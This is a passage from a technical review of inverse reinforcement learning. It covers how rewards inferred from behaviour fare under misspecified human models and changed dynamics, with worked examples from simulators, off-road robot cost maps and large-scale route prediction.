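Skalse and Abate ask how far an agent can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They count the inferred reward as correct if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. Both standards apply to the problem in which the observer watched the agent.

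A model that assumes perfect optimisation tolerates no modelling errors by either standard. The usual noisy model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, tolerates more. By the weaker standard, it tolerates any agent that takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. By the stricter standard, both it and the maximum causal entropy model tolerate only a wrong guess about how noisy the agent is.

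Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred weights. As Villin and colleagues note, an agent twice as consistent as the observer assumes behaves exactly like one whose weights are twice as large. The observer would therefore overestimate the weights of a minute and a euro by the same factor, and the value of a minute in euros would still be right. Forecasts of how often the agent will choose each option would also be right, provided the agent is equally consistent in the new problem.

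In all the standard models, even an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics or the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a household with a discount factor of 0.90 gets no pleasure from owning a flat, but is just willing to buy one for 90,000 euros and sell it a year later for 100,000. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values the sale at 89,000 euros, and has to explain the missing 1,000 by supposing that the household enjoys being an owner. For a building worth a hundred times as much, the imaginary enjoyment would be worth 100,000 euros. The same error in the discount factor has a larger effect on the inferred reward when the purchase price and the discounted sale price, which nearly cancel, are larger.

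Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. No model of a person is exact, so small errors are unavoidable. However, the proof uses rewards close to zero, under which the agent is almost indifferent. For example, a driver who chooses the toll road 50.1 per cent of the time and one who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite but weak preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards would be natural.

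Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, partly because they measure the error in the weights themselves. The weights of the two nearly indifferent drivers are close together. But Hong and colleagues also show that when actions vary continuously, for any data set there is an agent that behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet whose true weights are very far from the inferred ones. They construct this agent by altering its behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

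They exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the weights change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the model's, averaged over the states the agent visits. If c is 1 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.02, so a typical error is no more than about 0.14. Halving D halves the bound. In experiments with simulated biases and with human players of a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model also led to small errors in the inferred reward.

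This is encouraging for efforts to improve models of people, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast in a new problem. Hong and colleagues point out that the new problem's dynamics can magnify a small error in the reward, so the resulting performance can't be bounded without knowing something about that problem.

### Weights that depend on the choice

Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed mapping from features to utility for the observer to find, even after accounting for biases and missing features. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared gambles with a good chance of a small prize to gambles with a small chance of a large one. People often chose the first kind but put a higher price on the second. A fixed utility implies the same order whichever way the experimenter asks. Slovic later argued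 in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to answer, and that how they are asked affects the result.

Marketing researchers have found that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, can make that other option more popular. For instance, a toll road that saves 10 minutes for 4 euros might attract more drivers if another road saved only 8 minutes for the same price. No model with fixed utilities and a random error attached to each option can produce this effect. In such a model, a road must beat every other option to be chosen, and the decoy is one more option to beat, so adding it cannot increase the road's share.

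Preferences can also reverse over time. Shah and colleagues describe people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. Except in an exact tie, no constant daily discount factor γ fits both choices, because the first requires γ to be at least 0.91 and the second requires it to be at most 0.91.

But a reversal doesn't always mean that the underlying rule has changed. If people instead divide the value of a sum t days away by 1 + kt, any k above 0.1 fits both choices, and the observer had the wrong formula for a stable habit. No single value of time fits the driver who cares more about time in the morning than in the evening, but an analyst can treat morning and evening minutes as separate features, each with a fixed weight. The analyst can also add features for the presence of a decoy or for how a survey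 worded its question.

Letting the weights depend on circumstances takes more data. Suppose the weights of minutes and euros may depend on five yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is raining or whether the driver is alone. If each circumstance shifts the two weights separately, there are 12 weights to learn instead of 2. If every combination of circumstances has its own weights, there are 64. For random draws, Fatemi and colleagues' bound on the chance of a wrong forecast is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of observations, so the same guarantee would need 6 or 32 times as many observations.

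More data from the same circumstances may not be enough, because an analyst who has never seen anyone choose with a decoy present cannot estimate the decoy's effect from other choices. And if the analyst treats every choice as its own circumstance, the model will fit all the observed choices but be unable to predict new ones.

A forecast can also be accurate when people construct their preferences as they choose, so long as they do so in much the same way before and after the change. Commuters who judge each toll against the one they paid yesterday may do the same at the new bridge. To predict their choices, the analyst has to include yesterday's toll among the features.

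### What the agnostic reading repairs

An agnostic guarantee avoids part of this problem because it doesn't concern the agent's true weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. If the aim is to forecast choices in the kind of problem already observed, it doesn't matter that the inferred value of a minute includes some of the value of comfort, or that a planning error is mistaken for a preference.

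What the guarantee limits is the learner's loss relative to the best weights in its class. Take the driver who values a minute at 0.30 and comfort at 3 euros, and suppose that every offer saves 10 minutes, with tolls spread evenly from 0 to 10 euros. The driver accepts tolls up to 6 euros on comfortable roads and up to 3 euros on uncomfortable ones. An observer who leaves out comfort would do as follows:

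| Toll roads on offer | Best value of a minute | Wrong forecasts with that value | Wrong forecasts with 0.60, learned on comfortable roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comfortable | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| Half comfortable | anything from 0.30 to 0.60 | 15% | 15% |
| None comfortable | 0.30 | 0% | 30% |

In the second row, a learner can match the best weights in its class and still be wrong on 15 per cent of trips, however long it learns. Only a new feature would reduce that error. The bounds for agents who sometimes choose badly don't help, because they count the driver's taste for comfort as a long series of mistakes.

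The last column shows a different failure. On comfortable roads, a value of 0.60 fits every choice, so neither the fit nor any test on similar roads reveals the problem. The forecasts go wrong when fast roads stop being comfortable, although the driver's tastes have not changed. Guarantees for random draws don't cover this change, and a no-regret guarantee covers it only if the learner keeps seeing what the driver chooses.

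Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the work leads to it could easily do worse, so a method that selects for accuracy may choose the first model. If a shortcut to the goal then becomes available, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work, and we could not have foreseen this error from its past accuracy.

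## Simulated tests of learned rewards under changed dynamics

Researchers can't observe a real driver's true reward, so they test learned rewards in simulators, where they write the true reward themselves. They train an expert to maximise it and show the learner only the expert's behaviour. They then change the dynamics, let an agent plan with the learned reward, and use the true reward to score what the agent does. For comparison, they usually score an agent that plans with the true reward, and sometimes one that copies the expert's behaviour under the original dynamics.

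Waugh and colleagues scored each method in their simulated routing game by how well it predicted the drivers' choices. Most of the simulations below measure utility shortfall instead.

### Separating the reward from the route

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn rewards that still work after the dynamics change. Their method trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. It estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

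D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Training alternates between the two. If it succeeds, the policy matches the expert and D is one half everywhere, so exp(f) equals the expert's own probability of taking the action.

This makes f a poor reward for a new problem. Suppose an expert in a maze turns left at a junction 90 per cent of the time. Then f is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for turning left and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for turning right. If a new wall blocks the left-hand path, f still penalises turning right.

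Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping and can account for the advantage of moving closer to the goal. The reward g depends only on the current state. With deterministic dynamics, the logarithm of a maximum entropy expert's action probability is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g can equal the true reward and h the expert's value function, each up to a constant. For a new maze, the analyst keeps g, discards h and plans again.

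An example in the paper's appendix shows why g must not depend on the action. An agent can take action a to reach state A, where its reward is 1, or action b to reach state B, where its reward is −1. Attaching these rewards to the actions instead of the states produces the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent with the action-based reward keeps choosing a and ends up in B.

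### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The first test used small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and planning with that reward produced optimal behaviour under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

In the second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze. It had to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. Only the state-only version consistently led the agent to the goal. The copied policy and the action-dependent rewards led the agent back to the blocked path.

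The third test used a four-legged simulated robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. They copied the expert's policy using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a discriminator but doesn't recover a reward. The copied policy performed close to the expert on the intact ant, but scored −58.8 on the disabled one. An agent trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward therefore closed about half the gap between copying the policy and training on the true reward.

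An earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories also learned a reward but transferred poorly. It scored between −43 and −45 on the disabled ant. In the maze it scored between −40 and −42, worse than the copied policy's −29.9. Fu and colleagues found that the method did poorly even in the original tasks.

Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance on a running task with no change in dynamics, where the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one scored 1,840. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on the action, and bases its shaping term on how much the agent can influence what happens next. An action-dependent reward can represent a dislike of effort, but Fu and colleagues prove that, when the true reward depends only on the state, no action-dependent reward gives the right behaviour under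 all dynamics.

### What the proof requires

The proof that g recovers the true reward assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and that training reaches its optimum. It also needs a "decomposability condition", which requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

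Otherwise, the learned reward can fail in the new problem. Suppose an agent moves on a chessboard and every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so that white squares are linked only to white ones and black only to black. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one is potential shaping, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. But if the new problem lets the agent stand still, it can collect the extra 0.9 at every step by waiting on a white square. Allowing the agent to stand still during training would have linked the two colours and ruled this reward out.

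*f-IRL* (2020), a later method that learns state rewards in a different way, relies on the same condition for its own transfer theorem.

Linked states are not enough to infer the reward from behaviour when the dynamics are random. Suppose a bus goes to one of two stops at random, whatever its passenger does. The stops are linked, but the passenger's behaviour doesn't reveal which stop they prefer. This example contradicts a theorem that Fu and colleagues state without requiring deterministic dynamics. Their proof relies on the false assumption that equal averages over the next states imply equal values for each of those states.

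Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different condition for recovering the reward. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy. With n states and a discount factor close to 1, they require P − I to have rank n − 1. Their example against the original condition has three states. The agent can't leave either end state, and from the middle state it moves to each end or stays put with equal probability. All the states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that the method cannot recover the reward.

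Whether that is true depends on what determines the moves. If the agent chooses its destination, the equal frequencies show that it values being in all three states equally, which determines its reward up to a constant. If the moves are random whatever the agent does, the frequencies show nothing about its reward. P is the same in both cases because it averages over the agent's actions. With two stops, P − I has rank 1, so the bus example meets the rank condition, but the passenger's reward remains unknown. The rank condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient.

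Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that large environments almost always meet the rank condition. They prove this for transition tables drawn at random, in which any state can lead to any other, and extend the proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles. Mazes and robots differ in that each state leads only to a few nearby ones.

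### Repeating the maze and ant tests

According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the adversarial method transferred poorly in several later studies, including Arnob (2020), Xu and colleagues (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022). These studies had all replaced the original training algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from less experience because it reuses old data.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the maze and disabled-ant tests and added three more, two with harder mazes and one with an ant whose legs were twice as long. Transfer depended on the training algorithm. When they learned the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses only fresh data, and then trained the new policy with SAC, the agent did nearly as well in all five tests as one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the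 original maze test but did clearly worse in the others.

These results partly vindicate the method. However, the same learned reward gave different scores depending on how the agent was trained in the target problem, so a low score in any test of this kind may mean that the reward is wrong or that the agent failed to optimise it.

The two papers explain SAC's failure differently. The first attributes it to the bonus that SAC gives for acting unpredictably. Its proof assumes an expert who maximises reward without such a bonus, so the learned reward gains an extra term that depends on the source dynamics. That would be a case of modelling the agent wrongly. The second paper attributes the failure to the instability that comes from reusing old data. An algorithm that reuses data but has no bonus could help separate the two explanations. The first paper tried one, but its training signal faded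 while it was still learning to imitate the expert.

### Two experts in the wind

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theorem that two sufficiently different environments make a reward transferable. Their agent moves on a 6-by-6 grid, and the wind sometimes pushes it one square further. They recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, at four wind strengths. Stronger winds make the two environments differ more. They drew ten true rewards at random and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert.

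Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then tested the learned rewards in a south wind, and on a windless grid where the actions had been rotated, so that "right" moved the agent down. In both tests, the shortfall shrank as the two source environments became more different, which agrees with the theorem. The effect was larger with rotated actions. The method needed a lot of data: with 100 moves per demonstration, the largest data set contained 200 million moves, for a problem with only 144 combinations of square and action. They suggest describing the reward with fewer features to reduce the amount of data needed. They did not compare their method with copying.

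### Better values, similar decisions

Hao and colleagues used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator has 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They altered how patients respond, the discount factor, and the amount of randomness in the treatment policy. The learner had 2,500 to 12,500 episodes of expert treatment from the source, and 25,000 episodes from the target without rewards.

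With 2,500 expert episodes and the least random target policy, solving the source and target equations jointly instead of in two steps reduced the squared error in the estimated values of patient states from 83.4 to 6.7. But the utility lost by following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends on how the treatments in a state compare with one another, so an error shared by all the treatments can distort the state's estimated value without affecting the choice. The joint method therefore had only a small advantage in this test for forecasting what a doctor would do.

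### When copying beats a learned reward

Villin and colleagues compared reward learning with copying the demonstrations directly. They generated random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each learner 100 demonstrations, and tested it under 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. Some learners could use demonstrations from ten source environments, others from only one. The table shows the largest shortfall over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" column, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of source environments. In the "unevenly diverse" column, some pairs were much more alike than others.

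| What the learner did | Source environments | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, choosing the most informative environments | up to ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learned a reward, using each environment in turn | ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copied behaviour with a method designed for varying dynamics | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied behaviour | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
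| Learned a reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned a reward with GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single source environment, plain copying had a shortfall about 17 or 18 per cent lower than that of reward learning. In the unevenly diverse case, copying did almost as well as a reward learned from all ten environments in turn. This is probably because one environment leaves much of the reward undetermined, so an agent that plans with the learned reward acts partly on values the learner filled in arbitrarily. A copied policy avoids this problem, though it may not suit the new dynamics.

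When the source environments were evenly diverse, the number of environments mattered more than whether a method used copying or reward learning. Copying from several environments did far better than learning a reward from one, though learning a reward from several did better still. When the source environments all revealed the same information about the reward, all the methods performed similarly across them.

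These results seem to contradict those of Fu and colleagues, whose learner also had only one source environment. But Fu and colleagues built in the assumption that the reward depended only on the state. Villin and colleagues' learner lacked this assumption, as did the action-dependent versions that failed in the maze. Fu and colleagues also chose changes that made the old behaviour useless, by blocking the old path or disabling the legs that the ant had run on. Random changes in dynamics can leave much of the old behaviour usable. Finally, Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy, whereas Villin and colleagues planned with its discriminator as a reward. Fu and colleagues had warned against this, because a fully trained GAIL discriminator gives the same output for every action.

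Villin and colleagues also tested 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A learner that chose its own mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The first learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

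### Experts built to fit the model

In the wind, sepsis and random-problem tests, the expert follows the same noisy choice rule that the learner assumes. These tests therefore measure the effects of ambiguity and limited data, but not the effect of a wrong model of the agent. Shah and colleagues' maze tests are an exception because they use biased agents. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their bounds to experts who don't follow the assumed model. Both bounds include an extra error term that depends on how far the expert departs from the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that more demonstrations cannot remove this term from their bound.

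The simulators also use the same true reward before and after the change, so they cannot test whether a person's mapping from features to utility stays the same.

The choice of target problem can determine which method performs better. Suppose a maze has two routes and a new wall blocks one of them. Copying the expert fails completely if the wall blocks the expert's route, but works perfectly if it blocks the other, in which case a learned reward can at best do equally well. Testing on 1,000 random sets of dynamics makes it harder to favour one method, but such problems are unlike most real ones. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the features only identify the states and actions, so learning the reward of one state does not help the learner with any other. It would help if the states shared features such as slope.

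## Tests on robots and drivers in places not seen in training

In most of the simulations above, a computer-generated expert follows the choice rule that the learner assumes, and the experimenters change the dynamics. In tests on real terrain and real roads, people teach the learner, and the experimenters mostly keep the dynamics the same and change the map or the goal. These tests are therefore better evidence about new places than about new dynamics. They include the two applications that Waugh and colleagues cite to support their argument, robots on novel terrain and drivers going to unseen destinations.

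### Following roads and hiding in trees

Ratliff and colleagues first tried maximum margin planning on a satellite image. They sorted its pixels into five colour classes and added blurred versions of these classes, so that each cell of the map also carried information about its surroundings. They then trained the planner on a single example path in one region of the map and tested it in a separate region. It kept to the road there if the example path had followed a road, and stayed among the trees if the example path had done so.

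The test uses a new place, with a new start and goal, described by the same features. One path was enough to distinguish two very different purposes. But the evidence consists of a few pictures, and the training and test regions came from the same image, so the colours meant much the same in both.

The second test used laser scans from a helicopter, with features such as elevation, reflectance and the local shape of the ground. In regions not used in training, the planned paths often matched the teacher's. Those that differed still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues compared their method with two others on these data.

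One was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from the local features and the distance and direction to the goal. It typically got 70 to 85 per cent of moves right, but its paths were poor. Even at 85 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting 20 moves in a row right is only about 4 per cent if the errors are independent.

For the other, a trainer marked areas of low, medium and high cost by hand, and a regression extended these labels to the rest of the map. The trainer had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced, and could retrain after seeing the results. The new maps looked right, but their paths had a clearly higher loss on the held-out data, probably because the best path depends on how many cells of road equal one cell of grass in cost, and the labels only rank the kinds of terrain. This comparison is the main measured result of the 2006 experiments,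 and it is a reason not to trust a cost map because it looks right.

### Costs that multiply

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, replaced the weighted sum with its exponential, so that a cell with features x costs

c(x) = exp(w·x).

The exponential keeps every cost positive, as fast planners require, and allows much greater contrast between costs. Suppose a single feature runs from 1 on a road to 5 in dense brush. If cost is proportional to the feature, the cost of brush is five times that of road, whatever the weight. With the exponential and a weight of 1, it is about 55 times that of road.

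One test compared the weighted sum with the exponential form on a held-out region of a satellite image, using only blurred versions of the grey image as features. The best weighted sum had so little contrast that the planner took roughly the shortest path, regardless of the terrain. The exponential form reproduced the teacher's behaviour well after six rounds of training. On a larger problem with colour and texture features, it also had a substantially lower loss on held-out paths.

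The transfer argument therefore requires a form of utility that can express the teacher's trade-offs, which need not be a weighted sum. Complex nonlinear cost functions often fitted the training paths more closely but did worse on new ones. An exponential of a weighted sum, with a few extra features learned by simple decision trees, did well on both.

*Learning to Search* also tests predictions about new options described by familiar features. A four-legged robot chose each foothold from 961 candidates, and a robot hand chose among 2,496 grasps for an object outside its 22 training examples. The paper shows pictures of the predicted footholds and grasps beside those a person chose. The predictions look sensible, but the paper gives no error rate for them.

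### Learned and hand-tuned maps for an off-road vehicle

Waugh and colleagues cite *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) for robots on novel terrain. The robot, Crusher, is a six-wheeled vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. It plans using a cost map made beforehand from satellite or aerial data and a stream of costs from its own cameras and lasers.

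People trained the overhead map by drawing example paths on an image of the site. At one site of about 60 square kilometres, engineers had already built a map by classifying the terrain and setting a cost for each class by hand. A team member who was not directly involved in making the cost maps drew the test paths. The loss is 0 when the planned path matches the drawn one and approaches 1 as the two move apart. Ratliff and colleagues report a loss of 0.551 for the learned map and 0.675 for the engineered one, a reduction of 18 per cent. Silver and colleagues report a reduction of 23 per cent for what appears to be the same test, which matches the percentage by which the engineered map's loss exceeds the learned map's.

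In a smaller test on a site of 2 square kilometres, an expert spent 40 minutes labelling terrain classes and 20 minutes tuning their weights, and the resulting map had a loss of 0.56. A map learned from example paths, which took 12 minutes to draw, had a loss of 0.43. When the learner used the same paths but only the expert's terrain classes as features, the loss was 0.52. About a third of the improvement from 0.56 to 0.43 therefore came from better weights, and the rest came from details that the terrain classes left out.

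Silver and colleagues then ran Crusher on two courses with each map. They scored each run by the total cost that the robot's onboard system assigned to the ground it drove over. Engineers had tuned that system by hand, so the scoring did not depend on the learned costs.

| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned map | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 |
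| First course, engineered map | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 |
| Second course, learned map | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 |
| Second course, engineered map | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 |
| Second course, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove slightly farther but over easier ground, and the total cost was 23 per cent lower on the first course and 15 per cent on the second. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial and found the difference in average cost significant at the 5 per cent level. Besides improving the driving, the learned map had a lower loss on drawn paths, which measures how well a map predicts a person's choices.

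The terrain was only partly new to the vehicle. Crusher had to cross ground that no example path covered, but *Learning to Search* explains that people had drawn one set of example paths for each test site. Learned maps also guided more than 600 kilometres of monitored driving at sites across the United States. This shows that the maps were good enough for regular use, but most of those runs had no engineered map for comparison.

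### When teachers take the long way round

Paths drawn by people caused a problem that computer-generated paths did not, because people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary. Suppose a teacher crosses a uniform field of grass in 21 cells and the planner needs only 20. Each round of learning raises the cost of grass once for every cell on the planner's path and lowers it once for every cell on the teacher's, so the cost falls. It keeps falling in later rounds, because the longer path is worse at any positive cost. A few such examples can make the learned cost of grass too low everywhere.

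Silver and colleagues corrected this by giving the increases the same total weight as the decreases. In the uniform field the two then cancel, and the cost of grass does not change. The correction clearly improved predictions on new paths when people had drawn the example paths, but it made little difference when a known cost function had generated them. Tests with most of the simulated experts in the previous section would not have revealed this problem.

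Small errors in the teacher's path, such as passing a little too close to a tree, also matter. Silver and colleagues let the learner replace each example with the best path in a narrow corridor around it, which reduced the loss on held-out paths. A wide corridor removed the benefit because it also smoothed away what the teacher was trying to show.

### Costs for ground the vehicle meets as it drives

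Crusher's onboard cost function is a closer test of novel terrain, because it has to score whatever the sensors detect. Over more than three years of tuning, engineers changed its structure 145 times and its parameters over 300 times. Operators provided the training data for a learned replacement by driving the vehicle by remote control for about 3 kilometres in total, over several months and in several locations and kinds of weather.

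Crusher uses a long-range planner to find a route to the goal and a local planner that respects how the vehicle can turn. Silver and colleagues learned one cost function with the long-range planner and two with the local one. For the second of these, they first replaced each demonstration with a similar manoeuvre that the local planner could carry out. They compared all four cost functions over more than 150 kilometres:

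| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Average motor current (A) | Safety stops per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.24 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner and adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

Each cost function had 295 trials, so the rates in the last column correspond to about 8, 16, 10 and 9 stops. Only the count of 16 differs significantly from the hand-tuned system's 8. The last cost function made the vehicle faster and strained its motors less, with no significant difference in safety.

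The doubled rate of stops is the most informative result about transfer. The long-range planner can turn arbitrarily sharply, so a moderate cost is enough to make it go round a rock. The local planner has to swerve across other ground to avoid the same rock, and it does so only if the rock costs more than the swerve. Costs that reproduced the operators' paths with the long-range planner were therefore too low for the local one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical work also suggests that a reward inferred together with one planner may be wrong for another. The switch between planners is the closest these experiments come to changing what actions do, and the learned costs did not transfer safely.

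Silver and colleagues scored these trials by signs of safety and wear, because they were testing the cost function and so could not use it to score the runs. The trials therefore don't measure prediction. They show that 3 kilometres of driving could replace years of tuning. But the averages combine ground that resembled the demonstrations with ground that did not, so they don't show how quickly performance falls as terrain becomes less familiar.

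### Taxi drivers and unseen destinations

Tests on drivers usually keep the map from training and change the destination. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, fitted a maximum entropy model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. The utility of a road segment depended on the context of the trip and on features such as road type and number of lanes. They used the model to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress.

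Such a model can predict routes to unseen destinations because each road segment keeps its utility wherever the driver is going. To forecast the route to an address that nobody in the data has visited, an analyst adds up the utilities of the segments on each possible route. A rule that copied drivers' turns would need an entry for every junction and destination, and would have none for the new address.

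Predicting the destination itself takes one more step. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B, and u is the utility of that stretch. For any destination D, let Z(A, D) be the sum of exp(utility) over all routes from A to D. By Bayes' rule, the probability of D is then proportional to

P(D) · exp(u) · Z(B, D) / Z(A, D),

where P(D) is its probability before the trip began.

For example, a driver might be heading for the station or the stadium, with equal probability at first. The stretch driven so far, from A to B, has a utility of −6. The best route to the station has a utility of −10 from A and −4 from B, so a driver going there has lost nothing. The best route to the stadium has a utility of −8 from A and −5 from B, so a driver going there has lost 3 points of utility. If we count only the best routes, the stadium's probability is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the station's by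 1. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the station's probability is about 95 per cent.

We can use road features to work out how far a driver has gone out of the way, but not how likely each destination was at the start. If we estimate that starting probability, P(D), by counting past trips, an address with no past trips gets a probability of zero, which stays at zero whatever route the driver takes. The fixed mapping from features to utility is therefore better for predicting how people will travel to a new place than whether they will go there.

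### Half of all routes exactly right

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, scaled this approach up to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, training on 110 million trips. Unseen destinations were again one reason to learn a reward, since the researchers could compute each road segment's reward once and use it for every trip.

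A forecast counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route, which averaged about 100 road segments for cars. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. "Two-wheelers" are mopeds, scooters and similar vehicles.

| How the costs of roads were set | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3 | 45.1 |
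| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Maximum margin, weighted sum of features | 42.4 | 46.9 |
| Maximum entropy, weighted sum of features | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| New method, weighted sum of features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| New method, neural network | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| New method, neural network plus one parameter per segment | 50.3 | 55.6 |

The new method treats a driver's next few choices as noisy and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. It becomes the maximum entropy method if every step is noisy and maximum margin planning if none is. It worked best with ten noisy steps. But with the richest reward model, it beat maximum entropy by only 0.2 percentage points for cars, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of method.

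Maximum margin planning did slightly worse than hand-tuned penalties for cars. This fits the earlier analysis of its hinge loss, which can favour uninformative weights when people don't always make the same choice. The method has a no-regret bound that holds for any teacher, but a model with specific assumptions about noise predicted these drivers better.

In the worldwide test on cars, learning raised the share of correct routes from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent. Barnes and colleagues describe this gain of about 7 percentage points as a 15.9 per cent improvement, which is the relative increase. A more lenient measure, the number of segments shared by the predicted and actual routes divided by the number in either, rose from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

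A navigation service needs the single best route, but a transport planner needs to know how traffic will divide between routes. Improving a model for one purpose can make it worse for the other. When Barnes and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with one parameter for every segment, the share of correct routes for cars rose from 45.5 to 49.3 per cent, but the log loss of the forecast probabilities worsened from 3.9 to 26.7. Adding the neural network reduced the log loss to 2.9.

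The training and test trips come from the same two weeks, split by date, so both sets cover the same roads and population. The test trips are new, but not all of them go to new destinations, and a commuter's regular trip may appear in both sets. The drivers were also using the app's navigation, so some routes may reflect its existing advice as well as the drivers' own preferences.

### What would carry over to a new road

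The model in the last row of the table has a reward parameter for every existing road segment. For both cars and two-wheelers, adding these parameters to the neural network accounts for more than half of the total gain over hand-tuned penalties. They help partly by correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The learned parameter offset that error, so the model no longer predicted that drivers would take a long detour.

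But such a parameter gives no information about any other road. Like Ng and Russell's table of rewards, it can't be used for an unbuilt bridge, so a forecast there has to rely on features. The row for the neural network alone is a better guide to how well that would work. For cars, the network alone scores 3.5 percentage points above hand-tuned penalties, compared with 7.6 for the full model. Even the 3.5-point gain may be optimistic for a new bridge, because the network was tested on roads it had also been trained on.

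Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and found that performance fell when they applied the models to other regions. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but the same feature may also describe different conditions in different places. An "unpaved road" may be a firm track in one region and deep mud in another, so drivers with the same preferences would treat it differently in each. The test changes both the place and the drivers, so it cannot separate these explanations, but records of the same drivers in two regions could.

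## Forecasts of people's choices after a new option or policy

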